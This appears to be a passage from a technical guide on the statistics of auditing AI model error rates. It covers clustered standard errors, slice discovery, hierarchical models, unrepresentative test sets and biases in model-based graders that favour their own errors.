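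Carried-over errors also raise the error rate. The agent in this example fails on 4% of first invoices, 4.8% of second invoices and about 5% of later ones. An auditor who starts a new conversation for every invoice would measure 4%, no matter how many invoices they sampled.

If the auditor scores a whole run as a single success or failure, dependence between its steps needs no correction, because the run is one output. An auditor who scores each step should cluster the standard errors by run. This accounts for both carried-over errors and shared difficulty, so the auditor does not need to tell them apart.

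### Searching for groups with high error rates

Auditors can compare languages or layouts because they know these groups in advance. *Slice discovery* is the search for groups that nobody has named yet. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search by having a language model write new test questions. The model uses web search and a Python interpreter to help establish the correct answers.

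The search starts with questions from an existing benchmark and grows a tree, in which each new question is based on an earlier one. Some steps look for topics the search has not covered, and others make small changes to a question already in the tree. To decide which question to build on, the program gives each candidate a score:

score = share of its follow-up questions that the model failed + β√(ln N / n),

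where n is the number of follow-ups tried from that candidate, N is the number tried from the question above it in the tree, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours places where the model often fails. The second favours places the program has rarely tried.

When the search ends, another model describes what went wrong in each failure. The program converts each question and its description into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then groups failures with similar numbers. A language model names each group based on a few typical failures, some at the group's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

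For Llama 3.1 8B, this produced 19 groups averaging about 13 failures each, while failures on the existing benchmarks formed only 4 groups averaging about 60. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit any group.

As with follow-up checks on failing layouts, the failure rate in such a search (86% for Llama on questions derived from MMLU) does not estimate the model's error rate in use. The groups contain only failures, with no count of similar questions that the model answered correctly, so they have no error rates of their own either. Because the groups are defined by a description of the error, an auditor cannot tell whether a new input belongs to one without checking the output.

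To measure a group's error rate, an auditor needs a way to identify its members without looking at the errors. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to do this for online comments. The program repeatedly picked comments whose membership it was unsure of, and an annotator labelled them. For one group, a classifier trained with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels correctly classified 85.8% of test comments.

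This suggests that recognising a group's members can take little effort. But people had defined these groups beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well the classifier recognised members, not whether errors were more common among them. With a rule for recognising members, an auditor could draw new inputs from the group to measure its error rate, or use the group as a stratum in a later audit.

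### Groups chosen after seeing the errors

Any search for the worst groups will find some, even if errors are spread completely at random. Suppose the invoice model fails on exactly 5% of invoices with every layout, and the auditor checks 20 invoices from each of 50 layouts. The expected number of errors per layout is 1. The chance that a particular layout has four or more is only 1.6%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is

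1 − (1 − 0.016)^50 ≈ 55%.

On average, the worst layout in such a sample has an apparent error rate of 18%. The five worst layouts contain about 14 of the 50 errors, or nearly 30%, although they make up a tenth of the sample. All of this concentration is due to chance, but an auditor might reasonably report that errors are concentrated on a few difficult layouts.

Checking new invoices from the same five layouts exposes the mistake. In another 100 invoices, 20 from each layout, the model would make about 5 errors, not 14. In the original example, where the five layouts have a true failure rate of 41%, the model would make about 41 errors in each sample. In most real audits the second count will be somewhat lower than the first, because the worst groups in a sample are usually both difficult and unlucky. The second sample gives an unbiased estimate of their error rate.

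The problem gets worse as the search becomes more flexible. A program that can group inputs by topic, length, wording or any combination of these tries far more than 50 groups, so the worst group will look more extreme. Kim and colleagues largely avoided this problem by learning their filters on one set of outputs and measuring them on another. Their figure of 51.7% may still be slightly too high, since they appear to have picked the top three filters by how often each fired during testing.

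If new outputs are too expensive to check, the auditor can shuffle the right-or-wrong scores at random among the inputs and rerun the whole search, several hundred times. In the example with 50 layouts, the worst five would have about 14 errors after shuffling, so finding 14 in the real data would be no evidence of concentration, while finding 41 would be overwhelming evidence. Shuffling shows only whether errors are more concentrated than they would be by chance. The auditor still needs new outputs to learn how often the model fails on the layouts the search picked.

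## Corrected error bars in published evaluations and simulations

An auditor needs new outputs to confirm where errors concentrate, but can often correct an error bar using the scores already collected and a record of which outputs were sampled together. Most evaluators who make this correction use the clustered standard error, and some now use hierarchical models. Researchers test both methods on simulated data, for which they set the true error rate.

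### A clustered standard error worked by hand

Miller gives the formula as

clustered standard error = √(SE² + S/n²),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of outputs, and

S = the sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different outputs i and j in the same cluster.

Here s_i is the score of output i (1 if wrong, 0 if right), and s̄ is the average score, which is the estimated error rate. Two wrong outputs in the same cluster both score above the average, so the product of their deviations from it is positive and raises the variance. Two right outputs also have a positive product, while a wrong and a right output have a negative one. If errors do not cluster, these products roughly cancel and leave the ordinary standard error.

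Suppose an auditor checks five invoices from each of four layouts and finds 4, 1, 0 and 0 errors. The error rate is 5/20, or 25%. If a wrong output counts as 1 and a right one as 0, a wrong output deviates from the average by 0.75 and a right one by −0.25. Multiplying the deviations of two outputs gives 0.5625 if both are wrong, 0.0625 if both are right and −0.1875 if only one is wrong.

| Layout | Errors in 5 | Pairs with both wrong | Mixed pairs | Pairs with both right | Sum of products |
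|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 5.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 | −0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.25 |

The products add up to 7, so the clusters add 7/400 = 0.0175 to the ordinary variance of 0.25 × 0.75/20 = 0.0094. The clustered standard error is √0.0269, or 16.4 percentage points, compared with 9.7 from the ordinary formula.

A shorter calculation gives the same number. At the average rate, each layout would have 1.25 errors, and the four layouts differ from that by 2.75, −0.25, −1.25 and −1.25. The squares of these differences add up to 10.75, and 10.75/400 is 0.0269. The formula therefore depends only on each cluster's total, so the auditor is estimating a variance from four numbers rather than twenty.

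To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the difference between their scores on each question.

### Three benchmarks with related questions

In 2024, Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's figures, since the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

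| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information about a model's average score. Its 95% interval should be about ±2.6 points, but the ordinary formula gives ±0.9. A reader who relied on the ordinary interval could mistake a chance difference of two points from a target score for a real one.

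The correction is larger for DROP than for RACE-H partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has 3.3. The correlations within clusters also differ. For MGSM, where every cluster has ten questions, a design effect of 3.5 implies a ρ of 0.28. The same calculation with average cluster sizes gives about 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.54 for DROP, although the DROP figure is too high if some passages have many more questions than others.

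Miller judged from these results that the intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow. Meta had also applied p(1 − p)/n, a formula for answers scored right or wrong, to scores that allow partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide.

The value of ρ varies between models, so these ratios should not serve as standard corrections for the three benchmarks. An evaluator can recalculate the ratio from any new set of scores. If those scores come from a pilot run, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, because questions drawn individually would include few pairs about the same passage. The MGSM correction also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of problems. The ten languages are a fixed list, so the corrected interval applies only to average performance across those ten.

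### An audit that corrected itself

*The Granularity Gap*, a sycophancy audit of Gemini models, includes enough detail for readers to check its correction. It collected about 25 responses per prompt, and scores for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The design effect is therefore about 1 + 24.2 × 0.171 = 5.15. This reduces the 8,830 responses to an effective sample size of 1,716, so the correct intervals are 2.3 times as wide as the reported ones.

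The main conclusions held after the correction. Average sycophancy still rose sharply in the second of the three model generations and fell back in the third. The original test of this difference treated all responses as independent and gave a statistic of 294. A second test compared the generations within each of the 350 prompts and gave 243 (p ≈ 10⁻⁵³). A plain instruction not to agree with false premises also still lowered the average score, from 2.21 to 1.16 on a five-point scale.

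Dividing the original statistic by the design effect of 5.15 would have reduced it to 57. The within-prompt test gave a much higher value because every generation answered the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel. The design effect applies to an average score and would overcorrect comparisons between models.

This leaves the audit's closest comparison unsettled. Among the third-generation models, the Pro models averaged 1.46 and the Flash model 1.53, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors in the original test. Dividing by 2.3 would reduce this to about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference might well be significant in a within-prompt test, but the audit reports one only for the comparison between generations.

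The audit also reported that the correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness rose over time from 0.30 to 0.50. The test for that increase assumed that the two generations had answered different prompts, so according to the audit it overstates the evidence. The increase was 9.1 standard errors, and even dividing that by 2.3 would leave about 4 standard errors.

Grouping by prompt may not capture all the dependence. The author assembled ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had a language model write the rest from them. Prompts modelled on the same samples probably resemble each other, so an analysis that treats the prompts as 350 independent draws could still give intervals that are too narrow for sycophancy-seeking prompts in general.

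### A model card that cannot be corrected

Some disclosures leave out the numbers needed for a correction. Kaur examines one from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out harmful prompts, and four of its responses were judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

That is a rate per prompt. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not report how many were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses, but it cannot be calculated from the card. If the card counted every prompt with at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the sample. The card does mention that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which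 suggests clustering within prompts but does not measure it.

This gap is typical. None of the nine disclosures that Kaur reviewed included a measure of dependence, and together they contained only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Kaur proposes that developers report the unit they counted, the number of responses per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size, all of which they would already have when they finish an evaluation. Kaur also asks for two intervals, an exact one that treats trials as independent and another from a model that allows for clustering.

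### Simulations with a known error rate

Published evaluations can show that two error bars differ, but they can't show which one is right, because nobody knows the model's true error rate. A simulation can measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value.

Clustered standard errors do well when there are many clusters. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) repeated a simulated study 500 times and found that intervals computed with an allowance for clustering reached 95% coverage, while intervals computed without it fell short. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated benchmarks with 250 clusters and found that clustered standard errors averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary ones in three settings of increasing correlation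 and cluster size. The ratio varied between simulations, ranging from 1.24 to 1.50 across 30 repetitions of the weakest setting.

Specialised evaluations are often much smaller. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions in total. For each simulated model, they drew an overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and a number d from a gamma distribution with mean 1. They then drew each cluster's accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), and each answer in the cluster was right with that probability. They generated 200 datasets for each of 100 values of θ, or 20,000 datasets per sample size.

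In these small samples, ordinary and clustered intervals both contained the true accuracy too rarely, and only the hierarchical Bayesian method mentioned earlier had the right coverage throughout. Clustering does not explain all of the shortfall, since even with 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

This result is less general than it seems, partly because the simulated clustering is very strong. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6 and falls below 0.2 in fewer than 2% of cases. That is similar to the clustering among repeated calls on one input, for which Zhang and Martinez measured values from 0.50 to 0.93, but much stronger than the clustering among MGSM translations or Gemini prompts.

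The Bayesian method also had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions of θ and d from which the researchers had drawn the data. Under that condition, Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage at any sample size. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which the true accuracies were concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, or fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, while the method still assumed that all values were equally likely. Coverage stayed close to the target. These tests kept the original distribution of clustering, so they do not show what happens when an evaluator expects the wrong amount of clustering.

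### Why few clusters make the error bar too short

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, partly because the average s̄ comes from the same clusters. A layout with many errors raises the average and so reduces its own surplus over it. With G independently drawn clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average only (G − 1)/G of the true variance, which makes it 1% too low with 100 clusters, 10% too low with ten and 25% too low with four. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, show that the relative bias also shrinks in proportion to 1/G in regressions. The most common version of the method in economics includes a factor close to G/(G − 1) to offset the bias, but Miller's formula does not.

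The standard error is also an uncertain estimate, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors doesn't account for that. The usual remedy is to take the multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.26 for ten clusters and 3.18 for four. In the example with four layouts, the two adjustments widen the interval from 25% ± 32 points to 25% ± 60 points, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about the error rate across layouts.

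Neither adjustment solves a more serious problem that arises with error rates. In the earlier example, the company's suppliers use thousands of layouts, a tenth of them difficult, and the true error rate is 5%. The table shows approximately how a clustered 95% interval would perform for three ways of spreading 1,000 checks.

| Sample | Chance of drawing no difficult layout | Coverage of the clustered interval |
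|---|---|---|
| 50 layouts, 20 invoices each | 0.5% | 91% |
| 20 layouts, 50 invoices each | 12% | 86% |
| 10 layouts, 100 invoices each | 35% | 65% |

An auditor who draws ten layouts and happens to miss the difficult ones will find an error rate of about 1%. Every layout will have a similar number of errors, so the clustered standard error will also be small and the interval will end far below 5%. The auditor could not detect the problem from the scores. The two adjustments raise coverage by at most about one percentage point, because multiplying a very small standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96 still gives a very short interval. Even so, the clustered interval for 50 layouts is far better than the ordinary one, which covers the true rate only about 55% of the time.

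Simulations in other fields show similar shortfalls. *Recovering Direct Price Effects of Environmental Amenities in Housing Markets* (2026) found coverage of 85.1% with about 18 clusters. A *wild cluster bootstrap*, which creates artificial datasets by randomly reversing the deviations of whole clusters, restored coverage to 95.0%. But the intervals were wide, implying a standard error of 0.037 on average, while the estimates varied by about 0.025.

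A simpler bootstrap draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers this method in a software package for language model evaluations. The method accounts for clustering but does not correct for having few clusters. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026) simulated a more complicated estimator with ten clusters and found coverage of 87.0% for a bootstrap of this kind and 87.8% for the ordinary clustered method. The *jackknife*, which recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, had coverage between 94.8% and 95.6% for every number of clusters from 10 to 100. An auditor should not expect the same improvement for a plain error rate, because with clusters of equal size the jackknife variance of an average is Miller's variance multiplied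 by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters.

Comparisons have a further weakness when each cluster belongs to only one side. If a company tries a new prompt on the invoices of two suppliers and keeps the old prompt for a hundred others, it has 102 clusters, but only two show how the new prompt's results vary between suppliers. Pesaran and Xie show that the bias in the variance estimate depends on the smaller of the two groups. In their simulations with two treated clusters, adding untreated ones made little difference. Their correction reduces the bias in larger samples, but with very few treated clusters it can produce a negative variance estimate.

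### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* treats the layouts' failure rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the data. The beta-binomial model used earlier for clean samples is the simplest example for right-or-wrong scores. With its parameters α and β, the estimate for a layout with e errors in m invoices is

(α + e)/(α + β + m).

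With an average failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, α is about 0.12 and α + β about 2.33. A layout with one error in two invoices then has an estimated failure rate of 26% instead of 50%, because two invoices are weak evidence that it differs so much from the rest. For a layout with ten errors in twenty invoices, the estimate is 45%. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The estimate for each layout also uses data from the others, which affect it most when the layout has few invoices.

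NIST fitted generalized linear mixed models, a type of hierarchical model, to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. In these mixed models, the log-odds of a right answer depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a normal one. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to averaging the scores, but with narrower intervals. In simulations, the narrower intervals were correct provided that the mixed model's assumptions suited the data.

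The models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the first, which involved small tables of data, results varied more between questions but were more consistent on any single question. On the second, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, the pattern was reversed. The first task therefore has the higher ρ, and an evaluator who can afford more calls should use them on new questions there. Repeating questions would be less wasteful on the second task.

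Evaluations often have more than one level of grouping. Repeated answers belong to a question, questions belong to a topic, and topics belong to a field such as coding or cybersecurity. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents software that models all these levels at once and estimates the uncertainty at each. The software was designed partly for agent evaluations, in which a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an evaluation may have fewer than 20 results.

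The output is a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single score. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that treats a score of 25% on a benchmark as a sign of a dangerous capability. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% fall on opposite sides of that threshold, although the difference between them may be due to chance. With a distribution, the developer can decide how likely a true rate above 25% must be before acting.

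### The price of a hierarchical model

Unlike a clustered standard error, a hierarchical model requires an assumption about how failure rates vary between layouts, and that assumption is usually wrong in detail. In the invoice example, each layout has a failure rate of either 1% or 41%, but a beta distribution with the same average and spread would put about 2% of layouts above 50%. That would do little harm to an estimate of the overall error rate, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know how bad its worst layouts were.

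Mandujano Reyes shows that a basic mixed model and Miller's formula agree when outputs in every cluster are equally correlated. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have very different ones, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance when there are enough passages, but the mixed model uses a single compromise correlation for all of them. A large gap between the two standard errors is therefore a reason to examine the clusters.

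Leaving out a level of clustering can also distort the result. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects, first using a mixed model that allowed for differences between subjects but not between questions. It gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding a term for each question reduced this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired comparison. In another experiment, the fitting software estimated both kinds of variation as zero for weakly clustered data. This turned the mixed model into an ordinary one that ignored clusters, without warning, so an auditor should check the estimated variances before trusting the interval.

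Bayesian versions avoid some of these failures, but with few groups the prior for the amount of clustering strongly influences the result, as it does when a sample contains no errors. The four layouts with 4, 1, 0 and 0 errors show how little the data can reveal about clustering. If the overall error rate is 25%, these counts are only 2.6 times as probable with ρ = 0.5 as with ρ = 0.1, and 3.2 times as probable as with ρ = 0.8. The design effect is 1.4 at ρ = 0.1, 3.0 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.2 at ρ = 0.8, so two auditors with reasonable but different priors could report very different intervals from the same scores. Luettgau and colleagues describe their estimates as stable even with little data, but an estimate can also be stable because of its prior.

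Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that mixed models are hard to fit to the small evaluations that many developers run. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Luettgau and colleagues add that users have to check whether the fitting procedure has converged on a stable answer.

An auditor with few layouts can test how much the prior matters by fitting the statistical model twice, once with a prior that favours weak clustering and once with one that favours strong clustering. If the two intervals would lead to different decisions about the AI model, the auditor needs to sample more layouts.

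## When the estimated error rate is itself biased

A corrected error bar accounts only for how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. *Bias* is the difference between the estimate's average over repeated samples and the true error rate, p. Clustering alone does not cause bias, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. If every output is equally likely to be sampled, the estimates average p however strongly errors cluster. If some outputs are more likely to be sampled than others, the auditor can correct for this by weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. The audits of ten invoices from each of 30 layouts mostly gave estimates that were too low, but their average was right.

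The estimated error rate is biased when the sample has a different mix of inputs from the target population, or when the right-or-wrong scores are mistaken. Clustering then affects the size of the bias.

### The wrong mix of inputs

Suppose type k makes up a share w_k of the traffic and a share s_k of the test set, and the model fails on a fraction θ_k of it. The estimate averages the sum of s_kθ_k, while the true rate is the sum of w_kθ_k. Subtracting gives

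bias = sum over types of (s_k − w_k) × θ_k.

In the running example, the model fails on 41% of invoices with difficult layouts and 1% of the rest. If the company built its test set mainly from the invoices of long-standing suppliers, difficult layouts might make up 2% of it instead of 10%. Then

bias = (0.02 − 0.10) × 0.41 + (0.98 − 0.90) × 0.01 = −0.032,

and the estimate averages 1.8% against a true rate of 5%.

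A model that failed equally often on every type would give an unbiased estimate from any mix, because the differences in share always add up to zero. For a given error in the mix, the largest possible bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the failure rate across types, √(ρp(1 − p)), which is 0.12 here.

A larger sample makes the ordinary 95% interval more misleading. With 100 outputs, the interval is wide enough to contain the true error rate of 5% in about 27% of samples. With 1,000 outputs, it typically runs from 1.0% to 2.6% and almost never contains 5%. With 100,000, it runs from 1.7% to 1.9%.

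If the auditor can tell which invoices have difficult layouts, and knows from the company's log how common they are, reweighting removes the bias. The auditor calculates an error rate for each type and averages them using the traffic shares: 0.10 × 41% + 0.90 × 1% = 5%. The reweighted estimate is less precise because a test set of 1,000 contains only about 20 difficult invoices. Its standard error is 1.14 percentage points, about twice the 0.58 points from a sample with the right mix. Reweighting also assumes that the difficult invoices in the test set are typical of those in the traffic, and it cannot correct for a type that is missing from the test set.

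Evaluators of general-purpose models rarely know what share of inputs each type makes up. Kaur instead compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 on a measure based on shared words and 0.19 on one based on meaning. Between benchmark prompts and user queries, it was 0.057 and 0.055 on the same two measures.

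Finding no harmful outputs on one mix of prompts does not put an upper limit on the harm rate on another. Kaur proves this with a hypothetical model that does harm only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. To bound the harm rate in real use from test results, evaluators have to assume some link between the two mixes, and the measured gap suggests that they should not take that assumption for granted.

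However, the comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attackers may write prompts much like those in the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do. The bias formula also includes the difference in failure rates between the two kinds of prompt. The comparison measures only wording, so it gives neither the size nor the direction of the bias. Harmful requests probably produce more harmful outputs than everyday questions do, in which case the benchmarks would overstate the rate in ordinary use.

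### Agreement taken for accuracy

An error rate estimated from a representative sample can still be biased if the outputs are scored incorrectly. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often have a model check each output several times and rely on the verdicts that recur. A *latent class model* is a statistical method that estimates error rates from these repeated verdicts without true labels.

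Suppose a checker rates each answer N times. A share c of the answers is correct. The checker accepts an incorrect answer with probability a (the false acceptance rate) and rejects a correct one with probability r (the false rejection rate). If ratings are independent once we know whether the answer is correct, the chance that an answer receives k acceptances is

(1 − c) × Bin(k; N, a) + c × Bin(k; N, 1 − r),

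where Bin(k; N, q) is the binomial probability of k successes in N trials with success rate q. With a = 20%, r = 10% and ten ratings, a histogram of the counts has one hump near two acceptances and another near nine. The positions of the humps give a and r, and their sizes give c. Three ratings per answer are enough in principle, provided that the checker accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Without that condition, nothing in the counts shows which hump is which.

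If the error rates stay the same but the errors are persistent, the checker always accepts the same 10 of 50 incorrect answers and always rejects the same 5 of 50 correct ones. The histogram then has 55 answers with ten acceptances and 45 with none. The best fit is a checker that never makes a mistake, with 55% of the answers correct. More ratings would only strengthen that conclusion.

The repeated judgments that Zhang and Martinez collected were close to this extreme, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on the balanced benchmark. They fitted the binomial version in their 42 settings and compared the results with human labels. The binomial version underestimated the total error rate, a + r, in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for false acceptance contained the value from the human labels.

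The proposed remedy is to use the beta-binomial model instead. It includes ρ, so it can represent a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

| Result | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with the total error rate underestimated | 42 of 42 | 26 of 42 |
| Coverage for false acceptance, balanced items | 0% | 90% |
| Coverage for false acceptance, harder items | 0% | 57% |
| Average width of that interval, balanced items | 4 points | 53 points |

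The last row explains much of the improvement. An interval 53 points wide will often contain the truth, but it leaves an auditor with little idea of how often the checker accepts wrong answers.

Estimating ρ also takes more ratings per answer. With four, very different checkers can produce the same distribution of counts. For example, a checker with a = 15%, r = 10% and ρ = 0.5 on answers that are 50% correct gives each count the same probability as a checker with a = 38%, r = 5% and ρ = 0.71 on answers that are 25% correct. Five ratings remove almost all such ambiguities in theory, but in simulations the method was still inaccurate when errors were very persistent. With a true total error rate of 0.25 and ten ratings, the beta-binomial estimate was too low by 0.02 at ρ = 0.5, by 0.10 at ρ = 0.75 and by 0.19 at ρ = 0.9.

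Most of the misses on the harder items have another cause. In seven settings, the checker had no reference answer and accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones. The method assumes the opposite, so it swaps the two groups, and nobody can detect the mistake from the ratings alone.

True labels can reduce this bias. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct verdict for 10% of items, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the 35 settings where the assumption held, and from 27.3 to 4.0 in the other seven. These gains are somewhat larger than an auditor should expect, because the researchers chose labelled items in proportion to the true numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which an auditor would not know.

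They avoided this problem in a simulation with 500 answers, ten ratings of each at ρ = 0.5, and true labels for a simple random sample of 50. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error in the estimated share of correct answers, in percentage points. The *acceptance gap* is the checker's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for incorrect ones.

| Method | Gap 0.75 | Gap 0.20 | Gap −0.30 |
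|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, beta-binomial | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| 50 labels only | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Ratings and labels, beta-binomial | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Ratings and labels, prediction-powered inference | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |

Fifty random labels did better than 5,000 ratings in every column. Adding the ratings to the labels helped substantially only when the checker was good. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the share of answers the checker accepts and adds the average difference between the true label and the checker's verdict on the labelled answers. It did worse here than the beta-binomial version, but the researchers had generated the data from the beta-binomial model. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of labels but no assumption about how the checker errs, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who wants a single error rate.

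### A checker with the same blind spots

Using a second model as the checker removes the bias only if the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

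On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more than others, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. The estimated error rate is biased either way, because a model checking another's answers still approves the wrong answers they share.

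To measure the effect on grading, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A model's measured accuracy is then

share both get right + share both get wrong with the same answer.

Suppose the key model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, the tested model is wrong on 300, and both are wrong on 150. Both are then right on 650. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the 150, the tested model scores 650 + 50 = 700, which happens to be its true score. If they give the same wrong answer on 60%, it scores 650 + 90 = 740, so its apparent error rate is 26% instead of 30%. At the same 60% rate, a better model that is wrong on only 100 questions, including 75 that the key model also gets wrong, would score 775 + 45 = 820 instead of 900.

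Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the leaderboard data. Using one model's answers as the key raised the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and lowered the scores of stronger ones. A model that reads each answer and comments on it works differently from a fixed key, so these results do not show how large the bias is for that kind of grading.

Models that grade their own outputs provide more direct evidence. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles and then graded its own answers. It marked all of its right answers as correct, but marked only 4.3% of its wrong answers as wrong. An error rate based on those grades would be about 3%, when the actual rate was 61%.

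A model's low detection rate on its own errors does not prove that it favours them, because some errors are hard for any checker to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its own.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Verification Mirage*. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then checked the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each model's errors were. Each model was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would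 accept 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models worked through the question again without seeing the original answer, they still repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, in which the model identified the visual detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points relative to the best comparison method. The models were fairly small. In the five tested on both general and medical images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on the general ones.

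A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge of its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which covered 37 models and nine benchmarks, models that solved more problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. *CSWBench* (2026), a creative-writing benchmark, compared model scores with human ones and found that one evaluator favoured related models about as much as it favoured itself. Using a different model from the same developer as the judge may therefore do little to reduce this bias.

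A model also tends to be least reliable as a checker on the types of input where its own error rate is highest. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave a model flawed responses to improve, then had it judge pairs of responses. The model preferred the better response 87.7% of the time on queries where it had made the improvement unaided, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it had needed a user's feedback.

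### Measuring the checker's errors

An auditor who knows how often a checker errs can correct for it. If the checker flags a share d of wrong outputs and a share f of right ones, the share it flags overall is

q = pd + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (q − f)/(d − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders. The auditor estimates d and f from outputs that people have labelled. The corrected error rate becomes unstable as d approaches f, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

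The correction also fails if d and f are measured on outputs that don't represent the traffic. Suppose the invoice checker never flags a correct output, and catches 90% of errors on ordinary layouts but only 20% on difficult ones. About 82% of all errors are on difficult layouts, so d is 33%, the checker flags 1.6% of the traffic, and the formula gives the true error rate of 5%. If the auditor instead measures d on the test set with too few difficult layouts, d comes out at 58% and the formula gives an error rate of 2.8%.

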